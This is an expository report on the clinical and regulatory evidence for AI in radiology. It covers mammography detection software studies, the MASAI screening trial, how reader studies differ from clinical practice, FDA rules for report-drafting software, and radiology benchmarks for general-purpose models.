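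The result for sensitivity is much less certain. Only 156 women screened with ImageChecker had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity after its introduction was 77.3% to 89.4%. That range includes both no improvement and the gain of about eight points reported when the FDA approved the product. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity properly.

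ImageChecker may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and usually grows slowly, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the software's strength at marking the small calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS. Finding more DCIS might prevent some invasive cancers later, but it might also lead doctors to treat some women for DCIS that would never have harmed them.

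*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a later study, from 2011, that also found more recalls and lower specificity with detection software. Sensitivity did not improve, and the invasive cancers found with the software were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it.

### The larger study of digital mammograms

By the time Lehman and colleagues did their study, most clinics had replaced film with digital images, and radiologists had years of practice with detection software. The study covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists had used the software for 495,818 of them.

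| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Of these differences, only the higher rate of DCIS was significant. The extra false alarms of the ImageChecker years had disappeared, but there was still no sign of a benefit. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience with it did not explain the lack of benefit.

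Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues were concerned about this result but urged caution because it came from a subgroup. These radiologists used the software for most of their work, so the unaided readings were a small and possibly unusual sample. Clinics may also have used the software more for difficult cases. The researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between patients, but adjustment can't rule out this explanation in an observational study.

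### Why the benefit did not appear

ImageChecker's maker updated the product after 2002, and the digital mammograms in the larger study gave the software better images than scanned film. Neither change produced a measurable benefit by 2009. The algorithms may still have been too old, but these results count against the idea that small improvements would have made the product effective. They are weak evidence about software built by quite different methods a decade later.

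Another explanation is that radiologists learned to ignore the marks. Lehman and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which the software raises sensitivity by 20%. In 1,000 women, it would help a radiologist find one more cancer, but it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. After a few months of dismissing false marks, it would be natural for a radiologist to dismiss nearly all marks, which would explain why neither the false alarms nor the hoped-for benefit appeared in the later data.

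Reader studies gave this explanation some support. Lehman and colleagues cite a large one, based on images from a trial of digital mammography, in which the software's marks did not affect radiologists' interpretations. So not all reader studies of detection software were favourable, though the ones behind successful products were.

Radiologists may also have trusted the software too much when it marked nothing. In another large reader study, cited by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. The effect appeared for lesions without calcium deposits, which the software was worse at finding. Radiologists can ignore most marks and still be reassured when there are none, which would add few false alarms but cause them to miss some additional cancers. An omission from a drafted report could have the same effect.

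The software spread because insurers paid for its use, though this does not explain why it failed to help. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at more than $400 million a year, based on payments of about $7 per examination from Medicare and over $20 from many private insurers. A clinic could earn money by running the software on every mammogram, whether or not its radiologists found the marks useful.

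Fenton responded to the 2015 results with a commentary that became the Hospitalist article *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. By then the software had been on the market for 17 years. The FDA had completed its review in 1998, and neither the manufacturers nor the clinics had much financial reason to reexamine the software.

### A British trial with a better result

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on CADET II, a British trial that tested whether one reader with detection software could match two readers. Two people normally read each mammogram in the British screening programme, because two readers find more small cancers than one.

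One trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with computer-aided detection software, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. About 29,000 women had their mammograms read both ways, which allowed a direct comparison on the same images. Cancer detection was almost identical, at 7.02 per 1,000 women with the software and 7.06 with double reading, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% with double reading, a difference of about five per 1,000 women.

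This result is hard to reconcile with the US studies if the software did nothing, because a single reader with useless software should find fewer cancers than two readers. Either the software helped the British readers, or the second reader was adding less than usual. The trial can't show which, because no group had a single reader working without software.

The two sets of results are compatible if the software's value depended on whether it replaced a second reader. In the United States, it was added to a radiologist's ordinary work, so it was useful only if it made that radiologist more accurate. In Britain, it could save a second reader's time even if accuracy did not improve.

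### How laboratory reading differs from clinical reading

Radiologists read differently in a laboratory even when no software is involved. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The set contained far more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the experiment, and they differed less from one another in the clinic.

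Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got a result in the opposite direction. Ten expert readers in Australia each interpreted 200 past examinations again, some in their usual workplace and some in a laboratory. Accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than in practice, probably because readers found more of the cancers, although the change in sensitivity was not significant.

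Rereading might have looked better in the Australian study because the researchers deliberately included cancers that the same reader had missed the first time but other readers had caught. They planned for these to make up half the cancers in each set. A reader who looks again at visible cancers will probably find some of them in any setting. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the opposite because readers in the clinic sometimes had extra information, such as ultrasound images or detection software, that the experiments left out.

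Agreement between the test and clinical readings was moderate to acceptable, at 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.77 even when readers did the same test twice, so much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was lowest when readers could not see the woman's earlier mammograms, which is a reason for caution about reader studies that provide only the current image, as the QuantX and Chest-CAD studies did.

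In reader studies of software, whether radiologists respond to the output as they would in practice matters more than whether they are as accurate as they are in practice. If the laboratory makes them slightly less accurate both with and without the software, the measured gain may still be about right, but it will be wrong if the laboratory changes how they respond to the software's marks.

Radiologists could respond differently to AI in a reader study because their mistakes have no consequences. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a reader study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, acknowledges that its radiologists faced no legal, financial or psychological repercussions for a mistake. The study also could not reproduce the effect of knowing that a hospital will keep the AI's result in the patient's file. A radiologist who overrules a mark might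 have to defend that decision in court if the patient turns out to have cancer. This risk would push radiologists to accept doubtful marks more often in practice than in an experiment.

Prevalence is probably even more important. In the test with 19 radiologists, the software made 340 marks, of which 18 were on a cancer, or about 18 false marks for each correct one. In ordinary US screening, Fenton and colleagues estimated nearly 2,000 false marks for each correct one. Readers who see a correct mark several times an hour have good reason to take the next mark seriously, but those who see one every few weeks may not. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for this difference in behaviour.

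When makers report what share of positive results are right, FDA asks for a correction that assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same as disease becomes rarer. The correction works for a standalone test of fixed software on comparable patients, but a radiologist's sensitivity with software may change because the radiologist has learned how rarely the marks are useful.

### Differences between radiologists

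An average gain can hide large differences between readers. In the test with 19 radiologists, 17 became more sensitive with the software, and their relative improvement ranged from 11% to 88%. The relative increase in recall rates ranged from 5% to 94%. Some of this spread is noise, since each radiologist read only 31 cancers, but clinics whose readers resembled opposite ends of the range would have had very different results.

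*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) looked for ways to predict which radiologists benefit from AI help. Among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the effect varied considerably, and years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably identify those who would gain. Wrong AI predictions made radiologists' own answers worse.

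Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, which they are not. If a rib shadow looks like a nodule to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the same shadow misled both.

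These results help explain the mammography record. The same department, and even the same radiologist, can ignore good advice from software and trust bad advice. The results also weaken the argument that a standalone test is enough when the users are well qualified, since these qualified radiologists had accurate software and still did not use it well.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that newer software can help in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI was a version of Transpara, a product that had already done well in reader studies. It sent each examination to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious findings for them.

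*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
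| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, with almost no change in the false-alarm rate. With ImageChecker, radiologists had raised more false alarms without clearly finding more cancers.

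The rate of interval cancers is a stricter test of screening than the number of cancers it detects. More intensive screening can find more cancers, but finding those that would never have caused harm does not help patients. A fall in interval cancers would show that screening had caught cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed soon afterwards.

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse than screening without AI by more than a set margin, here 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With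 AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, but the trial counted a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. Finding more slow-growing cancers would therefore raise sensitivity even if the number missed stayed the same. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening round.

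Finding some of the additional cancers early was probably useful. Fifty-three were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, about half of them high-grade. Some of the 76 might never have harmed the women who had them. Later screening rounds are needed to tell how many, because early detection should eventually leave fewer cancers to find.

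MASAI also provides some of the best field evidence on triage, although its software did more than FDA's triage category allows. ContaCT and cmTriage only change the order in which people look at images, while the software in the Swedish trial decided how many radiologists would read each examination. If radiologists read unflagged examinations less carefully, as they might with cmTriage, the effect wasn't large enough to make the whole programme worse, but the trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks.

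The result may not apply everywhere, because all four screening sites were in southwest Sweden and used one product, and the comparison was with two radiologists reading each mammogram. A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram would save fewer readings, though its accuracy might improve by more. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England's health service has begun recruiting for a much larger trial called EDITH. It is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

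### What the reader studies got right

Transpara's reader study on 3D mammograms and the Swedish trial gave similar results. Sensitivity with AI was about five percentage points higher in the reader study and about seven points higher in the trial, and specificity hardly differed in either. The match is partly a coincidence, because the reader study compared individual radiologists with and without the software, on a different kind of image and an enriched set of cases. Still, the reader study correctly suggested that radiologists could find more cancers with this product without raising more false alarms.

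The false alarms seen in practice were also consistent with the older test with 19 radiologists. Anyone who converted its figures to a realistic number of cancers could have predicted that using ImageChecker would lead to many healthy women being sent for more tests. Reader studies seem reasonably good at showing how clinicians respond to software when they first use it and are paying attention. A product that fails in a reader study is unlikely to do better on a busy shift.

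Reader studies are much worse at predicting what happens after clinicians get used to the software. The later data showed neither the drop in specificity that came with ImageChecker nor any gain in sensitivity. A reader who sees a few hundred cases over two sessions, many of them abnormal, has no time to grow tired of false marks or to start relying on the absence of marks. In Lehman's study, the same radiologists missed more cancers with the software, and if that harm is real, only field data revealed it.

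Transpara's reader study also could not have predicted the largest benefit in Sweden, a 44% reduction in readings. Radiologists in the laboratory saved only about 12% of their reading time with the software. The reduction in Sweden came from letting one radiologist do work that two had done before. The safety of that change depended on the whole screening programme, so the researchers could only assess it by changing the programme and waiting to see how many interval cancers appeared.

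The long wait for trial results is a serious drawback. Women joined the MASAI trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and the main result appeared in January 2026. A developer that updates its model every few months would have replaced the tested version many times by then.

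## Report-drafting models in US device law

The FDA can ask for a reader study only if the software is a medical device. Only some products that write radiology reports are devices, and whether a general chatbot is one depends mostly on what its developer claims it is for.

### The exception for decision support

US law defines a device by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even if it comes with no hardware. In 2016 Congress made an exception, in the 21st Century Cures Act, for some of the software that gives clinicians information or advice. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four conditions to qualify:

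1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

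FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, pathology slides, and even ordinary pictures analysed for a medical purpose. Measuring something on the image and deciding whether a structure is normal both count as analysis. A model that takes a chest X-ray and writes "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" therefore fails the first condition. A radiologist's review of the draft doesn't change this, because review bears only on the fourth condition and the software has to meet all four.

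A written radiology report, however, counts as medical information under the second condition, so software can analyse a radiologist's description of an image and still qualify for the exception. The same sentence, "probable pneumonia, repeat X-ray in six weeks", could come from a regulated device that worked from the image or from unregulated software that worked from the radiologist's words.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

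FDA revised its guidance on the exception on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the revision was not "a fundamental deregulatory shift", and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) described "a significant shift" in FDA's approach to digital health. That article also covered new guidance on wellness products and FDA's withdrawal, on 7 January, of its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.

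Covington and Cooley are closer to the truth about software that analyses images. Congress wrote the image exclusion into the statute, so FDA could not have removed it by revising guidance.

Under the third condition, software that lists possible diagnoses qualifies, but software that gives one specific diagnosis does not. The change that matters most for report writing is that FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is enforcement discretion, so the software may still be a device in law, and FDA could reverse the policy without going to Congress.

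One of FDA's examples is software that takes a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist is supposed to review, revise and finalise the text. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings or make measurements, it stays under FDA oversight.

### Three products

That example separates two kinds of drafting product, one that works from dictated findings and one that works from the image. A chatbot is a third case when a clinician uploads a scan to it, because the clinician may be the only person who has proposed the medical use.

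| | Impression from dictated findings | Findings from the image | General chatbot given a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who claims the use? | The vendor | The vendor | Often only the clinician |
| Does FDA review apply? | Probably not, if the software meets the other conditions | Yes | Only if the developer intends a medical use |
| What is uncertain? | Whether the radiologist can review the basis for the advice | The type of device and the evidence FDA will want | What counts as the developer's intention |

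Suppose a radiologist dictates that a lung nodule has irregular edges and has grown since last year, and software drafts the impression from those findings. It proposes "suspicious for malignancy" and recommends a biopsy, citing a guideline. The radiologist can look up the guideline and see whether it fits. FDA also recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the vendor identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software, and point out missing patient information.

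A vendor that uses a large language model may find it difficult to show clinicians the basis for the model's output. FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up based on a woman's latest mammography report and other records. The maker states that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA still treats the program as a device because the clinician can't tell what information it used, whether the validation data was independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Vendors that license a general-purpose model from another company may not know all of this themselves.

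FDA also doesn't consider software for time-critical decisions to meet the exception's fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. In another of its examples, software uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. FDA regulates that software as a device even though it never receives the image. Software that writes impressions in an emergency department could therefore qualify for the exception with some patients but not others, depending on how urgent the decision is.

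FDA's reason is automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. It warns that clinicians may follow bad advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. An impression that leaves out a dictated finding could cause the second kind of error.

Many products combine several functions, and FDA assesses each one separately. Imaging Technology News lists AI findings, measurements and impressions among the features of DeepHealth's Reporting Pro. The feature that drafts impressions could qualify for the exception, but a feature that measures a lesion on the scan could not.

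HOPPR's Presto is harder to classify because it drafts from the output of other AI models, and its legal status depends partly on which models the radiology practice chooses. FDA generally accepts the output of a legally marketed device as medical information, provided the user follows the device's labelling. A summary of marks from cleared detection software could meet that test. Triage output probably could not, because makers label it as unsuitable for diagnosis. A practice that put triage flags in a report's findings section would be using them for a purpose FDA had not cleared.

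Software that drafts findings from the image is a device, and the companies developing it describe their products as investigational. It is unclear what kind of device it is. A maker could seek 510(k) clearance with existing detection or diagnosis software as the predicate, but software that drafts reports covering a hundred findings may differ too much from any predicate. The alternative is De Novo classification.

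The image exclusion only removes an exemption, so a general chatbot that accepts scans is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A developer that offers a model for general use may therefore have no device to submit, even if some radiologists ask the model to write reports.

A disclaimer doesn't necessarily settle a product's intended use. Section 801.4 of the device regulations lets FDA infer intended use from advertising, oral statements and the way a company sells its product, as well as from the label. A developer that promoted its chatbot to hospitals as good at interpreting X-rays would have a weaker case for calling it general-purpose. It is unclear how much promotion of this kind would lead FDA to reject that claim.

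Developers' terms of use have differed on clinical use. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A radiologist who edits and signs the report would seem to meet that condition. Google's 2025 terms for developers building on Gemini barred use in clinical practice. Such terms are some evidence of what a company intends, but a radiologist can't judge the quality of a draft from them, and clinicians can easily ignore them.

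Specialised models can raise the same problem. Harrison.ai offers its drafting model Harrison.Rad 1.5 online for research, according to the company's June 2026 announcement. The "research" label limits what the company claims, but a radiologist who used the model for a patient would see the same text.

If a company builds a drafting tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to radiologists, that company makes the medical claim, and FDA can ask it for evidence. When a clinician uploads a scan directly to a general-purpose model, there may be no company making such a claim. Someone other than FDA, most plausibly the hospital, would then have to enforce a rule that the model must pass a reader study before any use in report drafting.

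### Foundation models that FDA has cleared

FDA has cleared several products built on foundation models. In each case, the maker sought clearance for the product to report only a short list of named findings, regardless of what else the underlying model could do.

Aidoc started with its rib fracture triage software. The ICE Community reported that the company had put its CARE foundation model into a new version and obtained clearance for it. In May 2025, FDA cleared another Aidoc triage product, which looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In January 2026, that product became the predicate for a broader one that flags 11 conditions on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture.

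Aidoc tested the 11-condition product without clinician readers. The test used 1,769 scans from six US sites, with 280 for each condition, about half of them positive, according to FDA's summary. Three senior radiologists set the reference standard. The AUC had to exceed 0.95 for every condition, and it ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.00 for spleen injury. Sensitivity was at least 94% and specificity at least 95.7%.

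These are strong results for each condition, but the summary does not give the rate of false flags per patient. If the errors were independent, the reported specificities imply that about 24% of patients with none of the 11 conditions would get at least one false flag. In triage, these errors make radiologists read a few scans sooner than necessary, but they would matter more in a drafted report.

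Aidoc argued for equivalence on the grounds that each condition is urgent, both products only notify clinicians, and the two modules come from a locked foundation model, meaning one that does not change in use. All 34 of its submissions since 2018 have succeeded, according to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, and the process has become fairly routine. Neither product checks for pulmonary embolism, but the conclusion of FDA's published summary describes both as tools for suspected cases of it, presumably because Aidoc reused text from an earlier file. FDA cleared a further Aidoc submission for flagging four more findings, including pneumothorax and shoulder fractures.

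FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, from a2z Radiology AI, in November 2025 to flag seven urgent findings on abdominal CT scans. The product was tested on 675 scans from 12 sites, again without a reader study, according to Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025). The predicate was triage software for head CT, so FDA evidently did not require the two products to examine the same part of the body. The AUC was 0.976 or higher for five of the seven findings. Free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel, was harder to detect, with 89.3% sensitivity and 88.6% specificity at the balanced setting.

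Innolitics infers from how the company trained and tested the a2z product that it probably has a "generalist core" inside a "constrained shell" of permitted outputs, although FDA's summary does not call it a foundation model. The consultancy sells help with FDA submissions, so it has an interest in presenting this as a design that others can copy, but Aidoc's clearances also fit the description.

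It is less clear how far this approach extends. FDA's definition of triage software bars it from giving any information from the image beyond triage and notification. An alert that names appendicitis resembles a line in a report. With 11 named alerts, the difference between triage and a list of findings depends heavily on the instruction not to use the alerts for diagnosis.

DeepHealth went further in September 2026 with Chest XRay, detection software that marks the image the radiologist interprets. It covers nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the central chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. According to Imaging Technology News, a product built on the same model analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe. FDA usually expects evidence that detection software improves reader performance, but it is unclear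 whether DeepHealth ran a reader study or relied on a comparison with an older device.

Qure.ai, a recent competitor, did run a reader study. It tested qXR-Detect on 301 chest X-rays with 18 readers, including radiologists, emergency physicians and family physicians. The readers' AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.872 with the software, according to Innolitics. A stricter measure, which also scored whether readers marked the right place, rose from 0.689 to 0.751.

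DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound is the nearest thing to a cleared drafting product. Reuter (2026), in *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*, describes it as automating lesion detection, characterisation and reporting. According to HIT Consultant's *DeepHealth Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for AI-Driven Breast Ultrasound Automation* (2026), 16 US radiologists took part in the product's reader study, sensitivity rose by 8%, and interpretation time fell by 37%.

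| Product | Type | Permitted scope | Reader study |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Triage | Seven findings on abdominal CT | No |
| Aidoc's body CT product | Triage | Eleven findings | No |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detection | Four categories of chest finding | Unclear |
| qXR-Detect | Detection | Suspicious areas on chest X-rays | Yes, 18 readers |
| DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound | Detection, diagnosis and reporting | Breast lesions | Yes, 16 readers |

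The breast product shows that FDA will clear software that produces a report, at least for one organ. Breast reports are unusually easy to draft because radiologists describe lesions with a standard vocabulary and rate their suspicion on a standard scale, BI-RADS. Software can therefore fill in much of the report from a fixed set of terms. Chest X-ray reports are more varied, and a draft may have to mention anything from a misplaced tube to an old rib fracture.

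### Breakthrough designations for drafting software

Three companies developing broader drafting software received breakthrough designations from FDA in 2026. Congress created the breakthrough programme for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. This focus helps explain why Aidoc's designation covers only four of the findings planned for First Read.

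Cognita's designation came first, in March, and covers "multiple critical indications" on chest X-rays, according to its parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026). Mosaic belongs to Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice whose own radiologists could use Cognita's drafts. That could make it easier to collect evidence from clinical use, but Radiology Partners would also benefit financially if its radiologists worked faster.

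Aidoc announced its designation in June. According to Hall (2026), the company acknowledged that generative AI can make errors in reports and that radiologists may be prone to automation bias. It responded that a radiologist oversees and approves the final report. FDA rejected a similar claim when it refused Harrison.ai's exemption petition.

Harrison.ai followed in November. Its software uses the current image along with earlier images, previous reports and the patient's clinical history, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). These inputs could help it avoid mistakes such as calling an old nodule new. They also complicate testing, because a reader study that supplies only the current image would not match how the product works.

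Breakthrough designation is a poor predictor of clearance. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation, though some of the others were designated recently. The company has obtained clearance for two of its own four breakthrough devices.

None of the three drafting products appears to have reached the market by early December 2026. The two new types of AI device that FDA created through De Novo classification in the second quarter of that year were for neurological classification and burn wounds, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

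### FDA's work on generative AI

Before any of these designations, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to medical devices that use generative AI. FDA asked the committee's outside experts how to test these devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor their performance afterwards. The devices can invent information, and their makers may build on a foundation model that another company trained and can change. The committee only advises FDA, so the meeting created no requirements for drafting software.

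In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what makers of AI devices should include in their submissions. It covers the model's design, the training and test data, the user interface, validation and plans for monitoring. It applies to AI devices generally, so it does not specify which findings a report-drafting product would have to be tested on or how many readers a study would need.

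### Frequent updates and change control plans

Developers of general-purpose models often replace them within months, whereas the cleared Aidoc product uses a locked algorithm. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is FDA's main way of allowing updates without a new submission each time. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes if they pass the agreed tests.

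The plan for a2z-Unified-Triage gives an idea of what changes FDA will accept. According to Innolitics, the plan lets a2z add training data, adjust how it trains and combines its models, change how it prepares images, and support a wider range of scan thicknesses, but not add an eighth finding. A drafting product cleared for four findings would face the same limit. A plan could cover better detection of those four, but expanding to 100 would probably require further submissions.

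PCCPs are still fairly uncommon. Of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that referred to one, according to Innolitics. The Special 510(k) offers a shorter review when a maker modifies its own device. Makers used it 12 times that quarter, including for changes to model outputs and patient populations. Aidoc's 11-condition product has no PCCP, so its foundation model alone does not give the company extra freedom to update the product.

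A plan probably could not let a maker replace one general-purpose model with whatever its developer releases next. The maker would have to describe the change in advance, but it may not know how the next model was trained or what new errors it will make. Retraining a known model on more X-rays is much easier to specify. A maker could reduce the problem by continuing to use an old version, if the developer agreed to keep supplying it.

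A demanding standalone test of each new version is arguably enough for triage software, whatever changes inside the model, since FDA accepted standalone tests for triage in the first place. The argument is weaker for software that has to improve reader performance, because a standalone test can't show how radiologists respond to the new version.

An update could improve a drafting model and still make the signed reports slightly worse. Suppose the first version omits 10 of every 100 abnormalities and radiologists catch six of the omissions, so four remain in the signed reports. The update reduces the omissions to six, but by then the radiologists have come to trust the drafts and catch only one, so five remain.

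Qure.ai's qXR-Detect has both a reader study and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), so software that marks images can have both. In February 2026 the company said qXR-Detect was the only chest X-ray detection device with such a plan, according to Imaging Technology News. For a drafting product, FDA could make some updates conditional on a small new reader study, which would be slower than a standalone test but would show whether radiologists still catch errors in the drafts.

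## Tests of general-purpose models without a clinician

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers, takes days to run, while a new reader study for every model update would take months. Most of the public evidence on how well the newest general-purpose models interpret radiology images therefore comes from benchmarks.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a benchmark called RadLE from cases that radiologists find hard. The first version had 50 CT, MRI and X-ray cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the selection as "deliberately spectrum-biased", so a low score doesn't mean a model would do badly on routine chest X-rays. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

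A model outscored the trainees within about two months, though both the earlier results and these newer ones are now out of date. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 3.0 Pro the same cases and prompt. It scored 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. With 50 cases, the margin of error on 51% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the web result alone does not prove that the model was better than the trainees.

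RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. For each one, the model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and Claude Fable 5 led the 16 models with 758. Developers have released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, since Renascence's *AI Radiology Confidence Calibration* covered the results on 20 July 2026.

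The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models give every answer with full confidence, gaining 10 points for each right answer and losing 10 for each wrong one. The first answers all 200 cases, gets 120 right and 80 wrong, and scores 400. The second gets 110 right and 30 wrong, declines to answer the other 60, and scores 800. The second model would probably be safer for drafting, because the radiologist would know which cases it could not resolve.

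Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on RadLE 2.0 in accuracy alone. But on the first 50 cases, it had trailed radiologists by 26 points, even at its higher reasoning setting. The smaller gap may be due more to different cases or a different panel of radiologists than to any improvement in the models.

### Simulated exams and X-ray questions

RadLE requires one diagnosis per case, while a radiologist's report describes everything relevant on the image. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to report writing, based on part of the FRCR, the exam that radiologists in the UK take to qualify as specialists. They made 16 exam sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays each and asked models to describe the findings. A language model marked each sheet out of 125.

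The average pass mark was 73.2. The median score was 44.0 for GPT-5.4, 38.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the three passed any sheet. Harrison.ai's own drafting system, an extended version of Harrison.Rad 1.5, had a median of 86.5.

The company was testing its own product, and its setup put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.7 was limited to 100 tokens per answer, about 75 words, which leaves little room to reason or describe a complicated image. Gemini 3 Flash is a faster, cheaper model than Google's best. The scores therefore probably understate what general-purpose models could do in mid-2026.

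GPT-5.4 did much better when it could choose from a list of answers. It got 77.6% of 13,390 diagnosis questions right, compared with 82.0% for Harrison.Rad 1.5. It was slightly better than Harrison.Rad 1.5 at telling left from right, but worse at telling normal images from abnormal ones (70.6% against 82.8%). The multiple-choice score is a poor guide to drafting, because a drafting tool isn't given a list that includes the right finding.

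*ClinFusion* (2026) describes an open medical model that beat Gemini 3 Flash on six benchmarks of visual question answering, in which models answer questions about images. RadLE 2.0 seems to contradict this, because models trained for medical use tended to attempt nearly every case in that test and were often confidently wrong.

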